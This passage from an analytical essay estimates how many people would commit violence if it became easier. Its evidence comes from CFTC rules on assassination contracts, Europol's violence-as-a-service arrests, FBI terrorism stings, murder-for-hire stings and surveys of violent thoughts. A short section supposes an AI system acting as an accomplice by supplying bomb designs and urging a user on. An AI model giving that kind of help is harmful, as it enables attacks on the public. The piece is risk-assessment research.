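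US rules deal mainly with contracts that pay directly on violence. In 2024, the CFTC proposed to ban every contract involving terrorism, assassination or war. It withdrew that plan in February 2026 (Gayed, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, 2026) and approved a case-by-case review instead on 4 December. The agency expects to find that contracts settling directly on an assassination are contrary to the public interest in the overwhelming majority of cases (EconoTimes, *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). But if it issues no order by the end of the review, a contract may stay listed.

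The new test is whether an event within the forbidden activity determines how the contract settles. CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the draft rule from June, gives the example of a contract on whether a particular foreign head of state is killed, which would involve assassination. The agency was concerned that somebody might act to collect the payout, which is close to Bell's idea. It also worried that people planning an attack could buy "no" contracts to make the attack look unlikely. The campaign group Public Citizen objected that the draft narrowed the range of contracts open to challenge. It is not obvious how the test applies to a contract on a leader leaving office, since either a killing or a resignation would settle it.

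People had noticed long before that a market for forecasting violence could also reward it. Sukumaran's 2004 journal article *Cryptology, Digital Assassination and the Terrorism Futures Markets* compared Bell's scheme with a US government plan for a website where people could bet on terrorist events and intelligence agencies would study the prices for warnings. The plan's supporters wanted informed people to trade, but the best-informed person may be the attacker.

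In April 2026, the CFTC charged a US service member with using confidential information about a military operation to trade contracts related to the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. If the allegation is true, the service member tried to profit from advance knowledge of the operation, as Bell expected a killer to do. But the service member did not order the operation to win the bet, and the CFTC brought the charge even though the platform was not registered with it.

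### What the failures say about demand

A market for killings needs buyers, sellers and some way for them to trust each other. It can fail if any of these is missing, so its failure is weak evidence about the number of buyers. Suppose Bell's design would fail 99 per cent of the time if few people wanted to use it, and 95 per cent if many did. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely, and then saw the market fail, should raise their probability that there were few buyers only from 50 to 51 per cent.

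The small sums are better evidence, because people can pledge money before any killer appears. Newspapers in several countries covered Assassination Market, and people could contribute from home without speaking to anyone. Even so, it raised at most about $330,000 in its first four months, for targets millions of people disliked. If many people had been eager to pay for political murder and had trusted the site, the pools should have been bigger.

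The trust condition weakens that inference, although Besa Mafia's customers each sent thousands of dollars to a site that deserved no more trust. Free-riding probably explains part of the contrast, because someone who hates the chairman of the Federal Reserve can wait for strangers to pay for the killing, while a man who wants his wife dead cannot. The pledges therefore suggest that few people would spend a lot of money on killing an official through an untested website. They do not show what share of people would use a service that worked, and they provide almost no evidence about people who would rather attack an official themselves.

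### Violence-as-a-service

Europol, the European Union's police agency, uses the term "violence-as-a-service" for attacks that one party pays another to carry out. Most of the buyers are criminal networks. *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service* (Riehle, 2025) describes organisers who recruit young people online and instruct them remotely to carry out threats, assaults or killings. This lowers the networks' risk and makes them harder for police to reach.

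Organised criminals thus seem to have found the sellers that the hitman websites only pretended to have, and they don't need experienced assassins. ABC News' *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (2026) reports recruits as young as 13 and a "cheap build-your-own contract killer scheme". The actual fees are hard to establish, since they are agreed in private and a recruit may never be paid. Albanian Daily News' *Dutch Police Arrest Suspect Linked to 2025 Explosions in Germany* reports that status and a sense of belonging attract recruits as well as money.

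The arrangement avoids several of the faults in Bell's scheme. A network with a rival to attack has its own reason to pay, so it doesn't depend on thousands of contributors. It can choose the recruit, supply the weapon and give instructions during the attack, so it can more easily establish who did the job. The recruit still has to trust the organiser to pay, but a 14-year-old is easier to persuade than a professional killer and may not understand the likely sentence. Much of the risk and effort has moved from the person who wants the attack to a child who carries it out.

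In April 2025, Europol and eight countries, led by Sweden, launched a task force called GRIMM to combat violence-as-a-service. It now has 11 member countries. Europol's *Operational Taskforce GRIMM* reported 193 arrests in the first six months, and Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026) gives the total for the first year. The drop to 87 arrests in the second half does not necessarily mean that violence fell, because a new task force may start with suspects the police already know. The task force also identified more than 1,400 people linked to violence-as-a-service in its first year, according to Euronews (2026).

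Arrests have continued since. The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026) reports five arrests of alleged organisers or recruiters in August and September 2026. One was a man in his mid-20s in Paris, whom police suspect of instigating preparations for a murder. Another was a 21-year-old Swede in Sitges, Spain.

The eight founding countries have about 210 million inhabitants, so the first year's figures come to about 7 identified people and 1.3 arrests per million. The true rates are lower because three more countries joined, but they are still likely to be well above the 0.08 serious orders per million adults a year that the hitman website received. The two sets of figures measure different things, though, because the European ones include recruiters and organisers as well as attackers, and assaults as well as murders. They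 are better evidence of how many people will take part in violence for a reward than of how many want to buy it.

### More violence, or the same violence by other people?

Cheaper hiring could leave the number of attacks unchanged. A gang that would have sent one of its own members to shoot a rival may send a hired teenager instead, which changes who goes to prison and perhaps who gets drawn into crime. This is displacement of the attacker rather than of the method or target.

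Hiring attackers could also lead to more attacks. A gang leader who would have let an insult pass rather than risk losing a trusted member can now order a bombing at little risk to himself. In Becker's model, offences should rise when the chance of conviction falls, as it does here for the person ordering the attack. Hiring locally also makes distant attacks easier. Dutch police arrested a suspect over explosions in Germany, and GRIMM has pursued people accused of directing crimes from abroad. Some of those attacks might not have happened if the organisers had needed to travel or send their own people.

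Deaths may rise less than attempts, since many of the recruits are inexperienced, according to Europol. If a network used to order ten shootings a year and hit its target in six, and now orders 20 with beginners who succeed 30 per cent of the time, it still hits six. Bystanders, however, face twice as many shootings.

We cannot tell from GRIMM's figures which of these has happened, because they count people rather than attacks and begin in April 2025, after the recruiting was already under way. They also rise when the police work harder. Officials believe the problem is growing, and one told ABC News it was "spreading like wildfire", but online recruitment could spread while attacks by the gangs' own members fall. A proper test would compare shootings, bombings and killings before and after online recruitment reached each country, and follow fees over the same period to estimate the elasticity.

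There is still a fairly good case that attempts increased somewhat, because the networks already had enemies and the new method removed much of the personal risk of attacking them. That reasoning applies to groups with a continuing use for violence, but it gives much less reason to expect the same response from an ordinary person with no feud.

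## What can sting operations tell us about people who would act if given the means?

Police officers and informants sometimes offer a bomb, a gun or a hired killer to someone who has none, and then arrest whoever accepts. These stings are unintended experiments on latent demand for crime, because they remove almost all the difficulty of committing one, and court records show who went ahead. The largest set of cases comes from the United States, where the FBI has run stings against suspected terrorists since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many of the suspects had no organisation behind them, unlike the teenagers hired by gangs in Europe.

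### What a clean experiment would need

To measure willingness with a sting operation, a researcher would pick people at random, make each the same offer once, without pressure, and record every refusal. The share who accepted would estimate the share of the population who would act if given the means.

Ethics aside, the experiment would need a huge sample. If everyone in a sample of n people refuses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. If all 100,000 people in a sample refused, the rate could still be 30 per million, or 300 willing attackers among ten million people. Ruling out a rate above one per million would take three million refusals without a single acceptance.

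The share of sting targets who accept an offer is weak evidence about everyone else, because the targets are not chosen at random. Mother Jones' *The Informants* (2011) describes how the FBI chose them. An informant would report someone who had, for example, made statements sympathising with terrorists. Agents checked the name against immigration and criminal records, and might then send in an operative posing as a radical. The FBI also sent many of its informants into Muslim communities, so the cases partly reflect where it looked. Peter Ahearn, a retired FBI agent who defends stings, conceded that "if you concentrate more people on a problem, you'll find more problems."

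People who refuse to take part in a sting mostly leave no record. *Explaining the Emergence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Investigations* (Norris, 2019) mentions two men who did not go along. Al-Akili worked out that an acquaintance was an informant and went public. Samy Hamzeh turned away from violence after imams convinced him that Islam forbade terrorism. Both men still ended up in the records, because the FBI arrested Al-Akili over a photograph of him holding a gun, and informants pressed Hamzeh into an illegal weapons deal.

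Pressure from informants makes even acceptances hard to interpret, because pressure that rarely works can still draw in far more people than the sting was meant to find. Suppose informants approach 10,000 people, ten of whom would attack if they had the means, and nine of those ten accept. One in a hundred of the other 9,990 gives in after months of persuasion, which adds about 100 people. Prosecutors then have about 109 defendants, and only nine of them, or 8 per cent, were willing before the informant arrived.

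### What the prosecutions add up to

The journalist Trevor Aaronson, who led the Mother Jones investigation, counted 508 defendants in cases that the Justice Department classed as terrorism-related. Nearly half of the prosecutions involved an informant. Stings accounted for 158 of the defendants, and 49 of those 158 joined plots led by an agent provocateur, an FBI operative who instigates the crime.

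Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk, a legal scholar and a sociologist, went further in *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases* (2015). They built a database of 580 terrorism prosecutions since the 2001 attacks, of which 317 involved an informant or undercover agent. They then checked each of the 317 for twenty signs of entrapment. BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis* lists the six they treated as most important:

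- the defendant had no earlier involvement with terrorism
- the government proposed the crime
- someone had to pressure or persuade the defendant
- someone offered cash or another incentive
- the defendant was reluctant
- the government directed the crime once it was under way

Only 53 of the 317 cases had none of the twenty signs. The other 264 averaged 5.3 signs each, including 2.5 of the main six. Cases involving a specific attack plot had significantly more signs than the rest, so the government had often done the most to shape the most alarming cases.

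These signs were chosen to answer a legal question, and they are only a loose guide to latent demand. A person who has long wanted to attack but lacks the means may well have no earlier involvement with terrorism, and would probably let a more experienced partner direct the operation. The case would then show two of the six signs even though the person already wanted to attack. Reluctance, pressure and payment are better evidence that the informant created the motive.

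Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk also estimated that about 9 per cent of all jihadi prosecutions, and 5 per cent of those involving an informant, had probably stopped a genuine threat. Not all of the 317 informant cases were jihadi, so that 5 per cent represents at most about 16 cases.

Later counts are less detailed. The Intercept's *FBI Stings Zero In on ISIS Sympathizers. Few Have Terrorist Links* (2017) found 63 arrests from stings aimed at Islamic State supporters. The Intercept's *Trial and Terror*, a database of international terrorism cases, covers almost 800 people, more than a third of whom the FBI caught in stings. VOA's *U.S. terrorism prosecutions since 9/11* uses a version of the database that runs to October 2017 and has more than 800 cases, a similar share of which involved informants.

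The 317 cases cover about thirteen years, which is 24 a year, or 0.1 per million American adults. The 53 cases with no sign of entrapment come to about four a year, or 0.02 per million. Both rates would be lower without people who never planned an attack, such as Tarik Shah, a karate teacher who pleaded guilty after agreeing to give al-Qaeda martial arts lessons for $1,000 a week. But both also leave out anyone who would have accepted an informant's offer and never got one. Informants can have met only a small part of the population, so counting those people could raise the rates by much more than removing cases like Shah's would lower them. Neither figure is therefore an upper limit on the number of willing people.

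### James Cromitie and the missing means

In June 2008 James Cromitie approached a stranger in the car park of a mosque in Newburgh, New York. Cromitie had a string of petty drug convictions and worked nights at Walmart for less than $14,000 a year. The stranger, Shahed Hussain, was a paid FBI informant with a fraud conviction, posing as a rich Pakistani businessman. Hussain later testified that Cromitie said that day that he wanted to die a martyr and to "do something to America".

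Hussain recorded many of their later conversations. Cromitie talked about hitting a bridge and, while watching the news with Hussain, said he would like to "get a synagogue". On 14 November Hussain told him that he could supply guns and rockets. From then on the means were available to Cromitie, but he did little with them. When Hussain came back from two months in Pakistan, Cromitie said, "I just dropped everything." They photographed planes at a nearby airport, and then Cromitie was out of contact for six weeks while Hussain tried to phone him.

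Cromitie, by then out of work, rang back on 5 April 2009 and said he had to make some money. Hussain reminded him that he could earn $250,000, more than 17 years of his Walmart pay. Hussain also offered a barber shop, a BMW and a family holiday in Puerto Rico. Cromitie went ahead. Within about three weeks, he and his first recruit had brought in two more men. On 20 May Hussain drove the four of them to the Bronx, where Cromitie left fake bombs in cars outside two synagogues. Hussain had to arm a bomb himself because Cromitie couldn't work out how.

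Judge Colleen McMahon gave all four men the mandatory minimum of 25 years, but said that Cromitie was "incapable of committing an act of terrorism on his own". In 2023 she ordered the release of the other three, writing that the men "never could have dreamed up" the offences by themselves (McMahon, 2023, *United States v. Williams*). She ordered Cromitie's release in January 2024 (Hill, 2024, *Judge orders release of 'Newburgh Four' defendant and blasts FBI's role*).

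The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld Cromitie's conviction by two votes to one in *United States of America v. Cromitie* (2013), with the judges disagreeing about what the recordings proved. The majority accepted that he could not have planned the bombing alone, but thought the jury could find that he was ready to join one if a real recruiter had asked. It also acknowledged in a footnote that someone who quickly agrees to an agent's proposal may have wanted to commit the crime for years or may never have thought of it before. Chief Judge Dennis Jacobs argued in his dissent that entrapment consists of getting someone to act on a general idea that would otherwise have stayed idle.

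The money matters more than the legal dispute for estimating latent demand. A sting makes an attack easier to attempt and makes it seem more likely to succeed, as a capable AI tool might. But Hussain also offered Cromitie a quarter of a million dollars, which an AI model would not normally do. Cromitie's behaviour between November and April suggests that access to weapons was not enough for him. The case is therefore weak evidence that people will attack as soon as they have the means, although his hatred seems to have been real.

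His three recruits may be more worrying. Each was to get $5,000, and at least one was fully committed within a few days. No one had spent months befriending them. They seem more like the young people whom European gangs hire than like hidden terrorists. Their case fits the earlier evidence that small sums can buy help with serious violence.

### Would they have found other help?

The FBI has answered its critics by arguing that someone else would have recruited these people. A former informant told Norris that agents believed if an informant "didn't draw them out then some extremist would". Michael Steinbach, then head of the FBI's counterterrorism division, told BuzzFeed News that it would be irresponsible to wait and let a suspect choose the time and place. Ahearn said that a properly run sting gives the target several chances to back out, and that "real people" call the police when someone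 suggests a bombing.

Some evidence suggests that people who looked hard for help could find it. Najibullah Zazi, who came close to bombing the New York subway in 2009, and Faisal Shahzad, whose car bomb failed in Times Square in 2010, both found militants in Pakistan to train them, and neither plot came from a sting. Ali Soufan, the agent who posed as Shah's al-Qaeda recruiter, said the FBI had intelligence that Shah was already trying to reach the group. If so, the sting replaced a search Shah had already begun.

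The argument is much weaker for suspects who had not gone looking. Norris cites the terrorism researcher Marc Sageman, who found no sign of the active recruiters that the FBI feared, and points out that no known recruiter has tried to win over a reluctant, inept person by offering larger and larger rewards. Agents did not always believe the argument either. When Cromitie left town, they told the local police not to worry, because he would never carry out an attack by himself. In another case, an agent persuaded an army recruiter to accept a man whom the government had prosecuted for terrorism. Norris interviewed 37 people, including 24 attorneys, some of whom had defended the suspects, so his sample is probably biased against the FBI. But the agents' conduct is hard to explain if they thought these men were dangerous.

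Steinbach also said that no court had ever found that the FBI entrapped anyone in a terrorism case. This record is a poor guide to what the defendants would have done without the sting, because juries tend to treat accepting the offer as proof that the defendant was already willing. That makes an entrapment defence very hard to win. Even so, Norris (2020), in *How Entrapment Still Matters*, found cases in which entrapment claims contributed to acquittals, hung juries or unexpectedly light sentences.

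Many current and former agents admitted to Mother Jones that nobody can say how many targets would have acted without an informant. The evidence suggests that a few targets, mostly those already looking for help, would have found it, and that most would not have.

### When software could be the accomplice

That conclusion is reassuring only while help is hard to find. A man who wants to bomb a building poses little danger if he can't design a bomb and knows nobody who can. If an AI system can give him a workable design and correct his mistakes, he no longer needs to meet a recruiter who will accept him. A real terrorist group would have turned Cromitie away, but an AI system would not screen out someone like him unless its developer had built in safeguards that work.

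The 5 per cent estimated by Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk is too low for a world with capable AI accomplices, because it counts only defendants who were a threat given the help they could realistically have found at the time. The other 95 per cent include people who had no wish to attack until an informant encouraged them, and people who had the wish but lacked everything else they needed. Better tools would make some of the second group dangerous but change the first group little. Nobody has published a count that separates the two groups, but one could be made from the existing files by recording, for each defendant, who first proposed violence, whether money was offered, and what the defendant did between meetings.

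Even people who wanted to do harm often lacked more than knowledge. FBI agents described the plans of Sami Osmakac, a mentally ill man caught in another sting, as "pipedream scenarios", and they were recorded worrying about whether he would turn up to a meeting. Hussain supplied the car, the weapons and a reason to keep going, and he trained Cromitie in person, yet Cromitie still couldn't arm the device. A chatbot that answers questions would replace only a small part of Hussain's help. An AI agent that can plan a project, order supplies and press its user to take the next step would replace more of it, but not the materials themselves or the nerve to use them.

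### People who asked for a killer

Murder-for-hire stings avoid one of the worst faults of the terrorism cases, because the suspect usually proposes the crime. Skip Hollandsworth's 2001 profile in Texas Monthly describes Gary Johnson, an investigator for the district attorney in Houston who spent years posing as a hitman. Typically, someone asked a friend or acquaintance where to find a killer, that person told the police, and Johnson arranged a meeting, where the client named the victim and agreed to pay. The client's willingness to pay was evidence of a motive, whereas Hussain helped create Cromitie's motive by offering him money.

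About a third of Johnson's cases led to an arrest. In every case, the suspect had said something serious enough for an acquaintance to report, and Johnson then removed the main obstacle by posing as the killer. Since two-thirds of the cases still did not end in an arrest, many people who talk about hiring a killer probably don't go through with it when they get the chance. The arrest rate is well above the one in ten messages to RentAHitman.com that led to an investigation, as one would expect, since asking someone face to face takes more resolve than filling in a web form.

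However, the lack of an arrest did not always mean that the person had refused to go ahead. Johnson learned that one young woman who wanted her boyfriend dead was a victim of his abuse, so he put her in touch with a therapist and social services instead of setting up a sting. She would count as harmless in the arrest figures, although she may have been willing to pay. Other cases presumably failed for lack of evidence.

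In the roughly twelve years to 2001, more than 60 people hired Johnson. Harris County, which includes Houston, had about 2.2 million adults in the 1990s, so about 2 per million adults hired him each year. *Contract Killings in Australia* (Mouzos and Venditto, 2003) covers about 160 completed and attempted contract killings known to the authorities over thirteen years. That is a rate of the same order, nearly 1 per million adults a year.

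These rates are 10 to 25 times the 0.08 serious orders per million adults that the fake hitman website received. The gap supports the suspicion that the website's orders greatly understate demand, since far more people seem to have asked around in person, even though that is riskier. The true rates must be higher, because the Houston figure excludes clients whose friends kept quiet and both figures exclude killings that the police never recognised as paid.

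But neither figure shows what would happen if hiring a killer became easy. Johnson met only people who had already taken the risk of asking someone. A safe, anonymous service might also attract people who wanted someone dead but were too frightened to ask.

### A decoy that anyone could approach

In 2013 the Dutch branch of the children's charity Terre des Hommes ran a sting in which approaching the decoy took almost no courage. Its researchers went into 19 public chat rooms posing as "Sweetie", a computer-generated ten-year-old girl from the Philippines. In ten weeks, 20,172 people asked her for sexual acts on a webcam. The researchers identified 1,000 of them, from 71 countries, and gave the names to the police.

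This was closer to a clean experiment in one way, because the researchers waited for others to make the request and so did not have to talk anyone into it. But their choice of chat rooms was far from random, since they picked ones where they expected to find offenders.

The operation also can't give us a reliable rate, because Terre des Hommes counted the people who made requests but not the people who had the chance to. The rate would be one in ten if 200,000 people used those chat rooms during the ten weeks, and one in a thousand if 20 million did. Dividing by the nearly three billion people then online would give about 7 per million, but almost none of those people ever came across Sweetie.

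The raw count of 20,172 requests is still informative. It comes to nearly 290 a day, for a crime that most people find abhorrent, whereas Johnson had about five clients a year in Houston. Much of that difference comes from the nature of the two crimes and the chat rooms' worldwide reach, so the comparison doesn't measure how much offending rises when a crime becomes easier. But these offenders could act from home, at little expense, against a child on the other side of the world, and they probably thought nobody would trace them. When a harm is that easy and some people already want to do it, a sting can find thousands of them within a few weeks.

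## Many people think about violence, so why do so few attack?

Stings reach only people whom police or informants have noticed. Researchers can survey anyone, and far more people admit to violent thoughts in surveys than any sting has caught. In 2025 Brian Hicks and Mark Ilgen of the University of Michigan asked American adults whether they had ever thought about shooting someone. About 7 per cent said they had, which comes to more than 19 million people. If one in a thousand of them attacked a crowd each year, the United States would have more than 50 such attacks a day.

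Nothing like that happens, either because most of these people lack the means or because they don't really want to do it.

### Thoughts of shooting someone

The survey had 7,034 respondents and ran from May to September 2025. The researchers recruited people by text message and by post, then weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex, race, income and political affiliation (Petrova, 2026, *Millions of adults in the US have seriously considered shooting someone*). Gizmodo's *Here’s How Many Americans Have Ever Thought About Shooting Someone Else* reports most of the steps between a thought and an attack as shares of all adults.

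| Step | Share of US adults | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ever thought about shooting someone | 7.3% | 19.4 million |
| Seriously thought about it in the past year | 3.3% | 8.7 million |
| Ever thought about getting a gun to do it | 1.6% | 4.1 million |
| Ever told someone about the thoughts | 1.5% | 4 million |
| Ever took a gun somewhere intending to shoot someone | 0.6% | 1.5 million |

The first row covers a very wide range of thoughts. Witner's *Have You Thought About Shooting Someone?*, which republishes a firearms company's hostile critique of the study, quotes the lifetime question. Respondents said how far they agreed that they had ever thought of shooting one or more people, and the researchers counted "somewhat agree" as a yes. A passing fantasy about a cruel boss and a week of planning would both count. The past-year figure of 3.3 per cent is better because that question was stricter,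 asking whether people had "seriously thought" about it (Center for Deployment Psychology, *By the Numbers 1 June 2026*, 2026).

According to the critique, only 3.83 per cent of the people the researchers contacted by post responded, and 0.39 per cent of those contacted by text. Weighting can correct for having too few young men in the sample, but it can't correct the results if people with violent thoughts were more or less willing than others to answer.

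The last row is the closest to an attempt and the least certain, because 0.6 per cent of the sample is only about 42 people. In another survey, described below, 2.7 per cent of respondents gave an answer about shark bites that was probably a joke. If the same share of the Michigan sample was joking, a quarter of those 190 people could account for the whole row. The true figure could also be higher, because some people who took a gun somewhere to shoot someone won't admit it to a researcher.

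Most of the thoughts seem to have been about a particular person. Gavin reports in *Thoughts don’t kill people, but study suggests options* that 51 per cent of the people who had these thoughts had thought of shooting an enemy, and about 10 per cent a family member. Respondents could choose several answers, and 25 per cent chose a stranger, which included both someone they had clashed with and people in a public place. Fourteen per cent chose a government official or employee, which amounts to 1 per cent of all adults, or about 2.7 million people.

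Hospitals recorded over 116,000 emergency visits for gun assaults in 2023, or about one for every 75 adults who had seriously thought about shooting someone in the past year. The comparison is rough, because one gunman can wound several people and not every shooting begins with an earlier thought. *Lifetime Prevalence of Nonfatal Firearm Victimization*, which uses the same survey, estimates that 5.2 per cent of adults have used a gun offensively and that about a fifth of them, or 1 per cent of adults, fired it when they did. Only 0.6 per cent of adults had taken a gun somewhere in order to shoot. If both figures are right, many people who fired at someone hadn't set out to do so, and a tool that helps with planning would make little difference to a quarrel that turns violent.

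### What people mean when they support political violence

Surveys about politics produce even larger numbers. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 8,248 adults in May and June 2025, in which 35.6 per cent thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims, such as stopping police violence or illegal immigration. Only 1.8 per cent said they would be very or completely willing to kill someone in a situation where they thought violence was justified, and 2.0 per cent thought it very or extremely likely that they would shoot someone in such a situation in the next few years.

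Even 1.8 per cent of American adults is 4.8 million people. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) reports 48 incidents of political violence in the United States in 2019. That is one incident for every 100,000 people who say they are willing to kill. Political violence has been more prominent since then, and in 2025 alone the activist Charlie Kirk was murdered and two Minnesota legislators were shot. But even ten times as many incidents would be only one for every 10,000 people who say they are willing to kill.

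Westwood and colleagues showed that much of the professed support isn't real. One cause is careless answering. A widely used question asked how far people felt it was justified for their party to use violence, and offered five answers from "not at all" to "a great deal". Researchers counted four of the five as support, so someone who picked an answer at random would look like a supporter 80 per cent of the time. Suppose nobody supports violence, but 31 per cent of respondents answer at random. The survey would then find

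0.31 × 0.8 = 24.8 per cent support

The other cause is vagueness. "Violence" could mean a shove at a protest or a murder, and the question leaves respondents to decide which.

To measure both effects, Westwood and colleagues ran four experiments with about 4,900 people. In one, respondents read a news story about a driver who had hit political opponents with a car, and then had to name the state where it happened, as an easy test of attention. Of the 31 per cent who failed, 38 per cent called the attack justified, compared with 12 per cent of those who passed. In a second experiment, the story was about a political murder, which 34 per cent of inattentive respondents and 4 per cent of attentive ones called justified. Among the attentive respondents, 99 per cent wanted the killer charged. Across the studies, the median estimate of support for partisan violence was 2.9 per cent, compared with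 18.5 per cent in earlier surveys.

Kalmoe and Mason, the political scientists who developed the older question, replied that violent views depend on partisan context as well as on how aggressive a person is. That may be true, but it concerns why people hold such views, not how many would act on them.

The same problem probably affects the figure of 1.8 per cent. Wintemute and colleagues tried to reduce it by not counting answers such as "somewhat willing", but two of the four possible answers still counted as willingness. If 3.6 per cent of the sample answered at random, that alone would produce 1.8 per cent. The answers are also suspiciously uniform. Exactly as many people were very or completely willing to kill as to injure, and the share willing to use force stayed between 1.5 and 2.3 per cent whether the target was a police officer, an election worker or someone of another religion.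 This could reflect a small group that is hostile to everyone, or people who weren't reading the questions.

Ohio State University's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025) describes how Ryan Kennedy, a political scientist, used an AI system to interview respondents about what they had in mind when they said that violence can be justified. Kennedy wrote in TribLive that almost 15 per cent said violence could sometimes be justified, but many were thinking of the American Revolution or the French Resistance. Only about 3 per cent had the present-day United States in mind.

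Correcting for these errors narrows the gap between attitudes and attacks, but most of it remains. If the true number of adults willing to kill for a political cause were a hundredth of the survey estimate, it would still be 48,000.

### Sixty thousand sympathisers and 25 attackers

Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist at the US research institute RAND, did a similar calculation for jihadist terrorism in *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?* (2017). He wrote it just after the deadly van and knife attack around London Bridge. Polls had found that 5 per cent of America's 3.3 million Muslims had a favourable view of violent jihadists, which he took to mean roughly 60,000 adult men. In the nearly 16 years after 11 September 2001, 25 homegrown jihadists carried out attacks in the United States.

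That is one attacker for every 2,400 sympathisers, or 0.04 per cent. (The commentary gives a far smaller percentage by mistake.) Over 16 years, the average is about 26 attackers per million sympathisers a year. The US homicide rate is 50 to 80 per million people a year, so these men committed jihadist attacks at a lower rate than Americans in general commit homicide.

Jenkins also calculated how many people would have died if more of the pool had attacked. The actual attacks killed fewer than 100 people in total, about five each on average. At that rate, all 60,000 people in the pool would have killed 300,000, and even 1 per cent of them would have killed 3,000, slightly more than died on 11 September.

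The size of the pool is uncertain, since a poll in which 5 per cent give an unpopular answer is open to the errors that Westwood and colleagues found. A stricter count, limited to the 1 per cent of American Muslims who said that suicide bombing and similar tactics were often justified, would reduce the pool to about 12,000 men and raise the rate to 130 per million a year. Jenkins adds that the authorities stopped more than three-quarters of plots. If all of those plots would have led to attacks, the rate would be at least four times as high, or about 520 per million a year, which is still only one man in 1,900.

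Charles Kurzman, a sociologist at the University of North Carolina, reached a similar conclusion from worldwide figures in his 2011 book *The Missing Martyrs*. Religion.info (2011) quotes his estimate that Islamist terrorists had recruited fewer than one in 15,000 Muslims in 25 years, and fewer than one in 100,000 since 2001. That is under three per million a year over the whole period, and about one per million a year since 2001. The book came out before the rise of Islamic State, which drew perhaps 40,000 foreign fighters to Syria and Iraq, still only about one in 45,000 of the world's Muslims.

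Kurzman also counts the Muslim Americans arrested or killed by authorities each year over alleged involvement in violent extremism. *Muslim-American Involvement with Violent Extremism, 2001-2025* reports that the count peaked at 90 in 2015 and had fallen to seven by 2020. Not all of these people planned attacks at home. Duke University notes that half of the 24 people arrested in 2019 were accused of supporting terrorism abroad.

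This thirteenfold fall happened even though cars, knives and guns were about as easy to get in 2020 as in 2015. By 2020, Islamic State had lost its territory and much of its appeal, and nobody could travel to join it any more. Some of the fall may also reflect changes in police work, since many of the arrests came from stings. But the harm must depend heavily on motive if it fell this much while the means stayed available.

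Deaths have been rare too. Kurzman's *Annual Report* counts 141 people killed by Muslim-American extremists between 11 September 2001 and the end of 2020, a period with more than 309,000 murders. But one person can raise such a total quickly. In January 2025 a man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people, about a tenth of the 19-year total.

### Why so few?

The simplest explanation is that hardly anyone wants to kill strangers. John Mueller, a political scientist, argued in 2006 that the United States had seen so few attacks since 2001 because it contained almost no terrorists. Some of the best evidence for this comes from terrorists themselves. Kurzman told RFE/RL (2011) that jihadist websites were full of complaints about how few Muslims were joining. These complaints are more believable because recruiters have good reason to exaggerate their support.

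Another explanation is that many people who join terrorist movements want something other than deaths. Max Abrahms, also a political scientist, argued in 2008 that people become terrorists largely for the company of other terrorists, which would explain why groups often carry on after their political cause is lost. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued that terrorists don't act as if they care mainly about the number of deaths, because they tend to choose elaborate methods that often fail and ignore simple ones that would kill more people.

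Jenkins's account of online recruitment fits this view. Islamic State offered membership, fame and the status of a warrior to anyone who carried out an attack. But most of its online followers could feel they belonged without doing anything, and could, in Jenkins's words, "turn off the computer and get a beer". The main problem for Abrahms's theory is that most of the American plots involved only one person. A lone attacker has no comrades, though he may imagine himself part of a movement or hope that it will admire him afterwards.

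Bruce Schneier, a security expert, gave a more practical reason in 2010: attacks are harder than films make them look. A plotter has to find materials and helpers, keep the plan secret and avoid mistakes, and many plotters are not very capable. This is convincing for bombings, since Faisal Shahzad's car bomb failed even though he had been trained. It is much less convincing for attacks with a car or a knife, which Jenkins notes take little preparation or skill.

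The police also stop many plots. Of the 12 people arrested in 2019 over activities inside the United States, the authorities caught ten before any violence, and the other two injured nobody. Kurzman says tips from Muslim communities led to the discovery of most American plots. Fear of informants also makes would-be attackers wary of recruiting anyone, which keeps plots small. But some of the stopped plots would never have existed without an informant, and stopped plots cannot explain much of the gap between the number of sympathisers and the number of attackers. Counting every stopped plot as a real attack would raise Jenkins's total from 25 attackers to about 100, out of 60,000 sympathisers.

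Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, two psychologists who study radicalisation, think it is a mistake to expect sympathisers to act. They describe opinion and action as separate pyramids. A person can reach the top of the opinion pyramid, believing that violence is a moral duty, and never take any action. Others act without strong opinions, for example because they are paid or are following a friend. James Cromitie's recruits and the teenagers whom European gangs hire seem to be examples. If McCauley and Moskalenko are right, Jenkins's 60,000 is the wrong denominator, because it includes many people who would never act and leaves out some who would.

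These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different forecasts of what would happen if attacks became easier.

| Explanation | If simple attacks get easier | If difficult attacks get easier |
|---|---|---|
| Few people want to kill | Almost no change | Few new attempts, but more of them succeed |
| Attackers want belonging or status | Little change, unless attackers win more admiration | Some switch to methods that attract more attention |
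| Attacks are hard to carry out | Little change, because they are already easy | More attempts and more successes |
| Police stop many plots | More get through if attackers leave fewer clues | More get through, especially if attackers no longer need helpers |
| Opinion and action are separate | The number of sympathisers does not predict the change | The number of sympathisers does not predict the change |

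The row on policing shows how harm could increase greatly even if nobody's intentions change. Police often learn of a plot because the plotter asks someone for help. If an AI system gave that help instead, fewer people would be able to report him. If the authorities now stop three-quarters of plots, and all of those plots would otherwise have led to attacks, losing that ability completely would quadruple the number of attacks.

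### The means were already there

A lack of means cannot explain most of the gap for simple attacks. Almost every adult in the United States can get a knife, most can drive, and tens of millions own guns. Both al-Qaeda and Islamic State urged their followers to use whatever was within reach, and jihadist websites carried detailed instructions. If the lack of a weapon or of knowledge had been the main obstacle for the 60,000 sympathisers, there should have been hundreds or thousands of attacks with cars and knives, but only 25 people attacked in 16 years.

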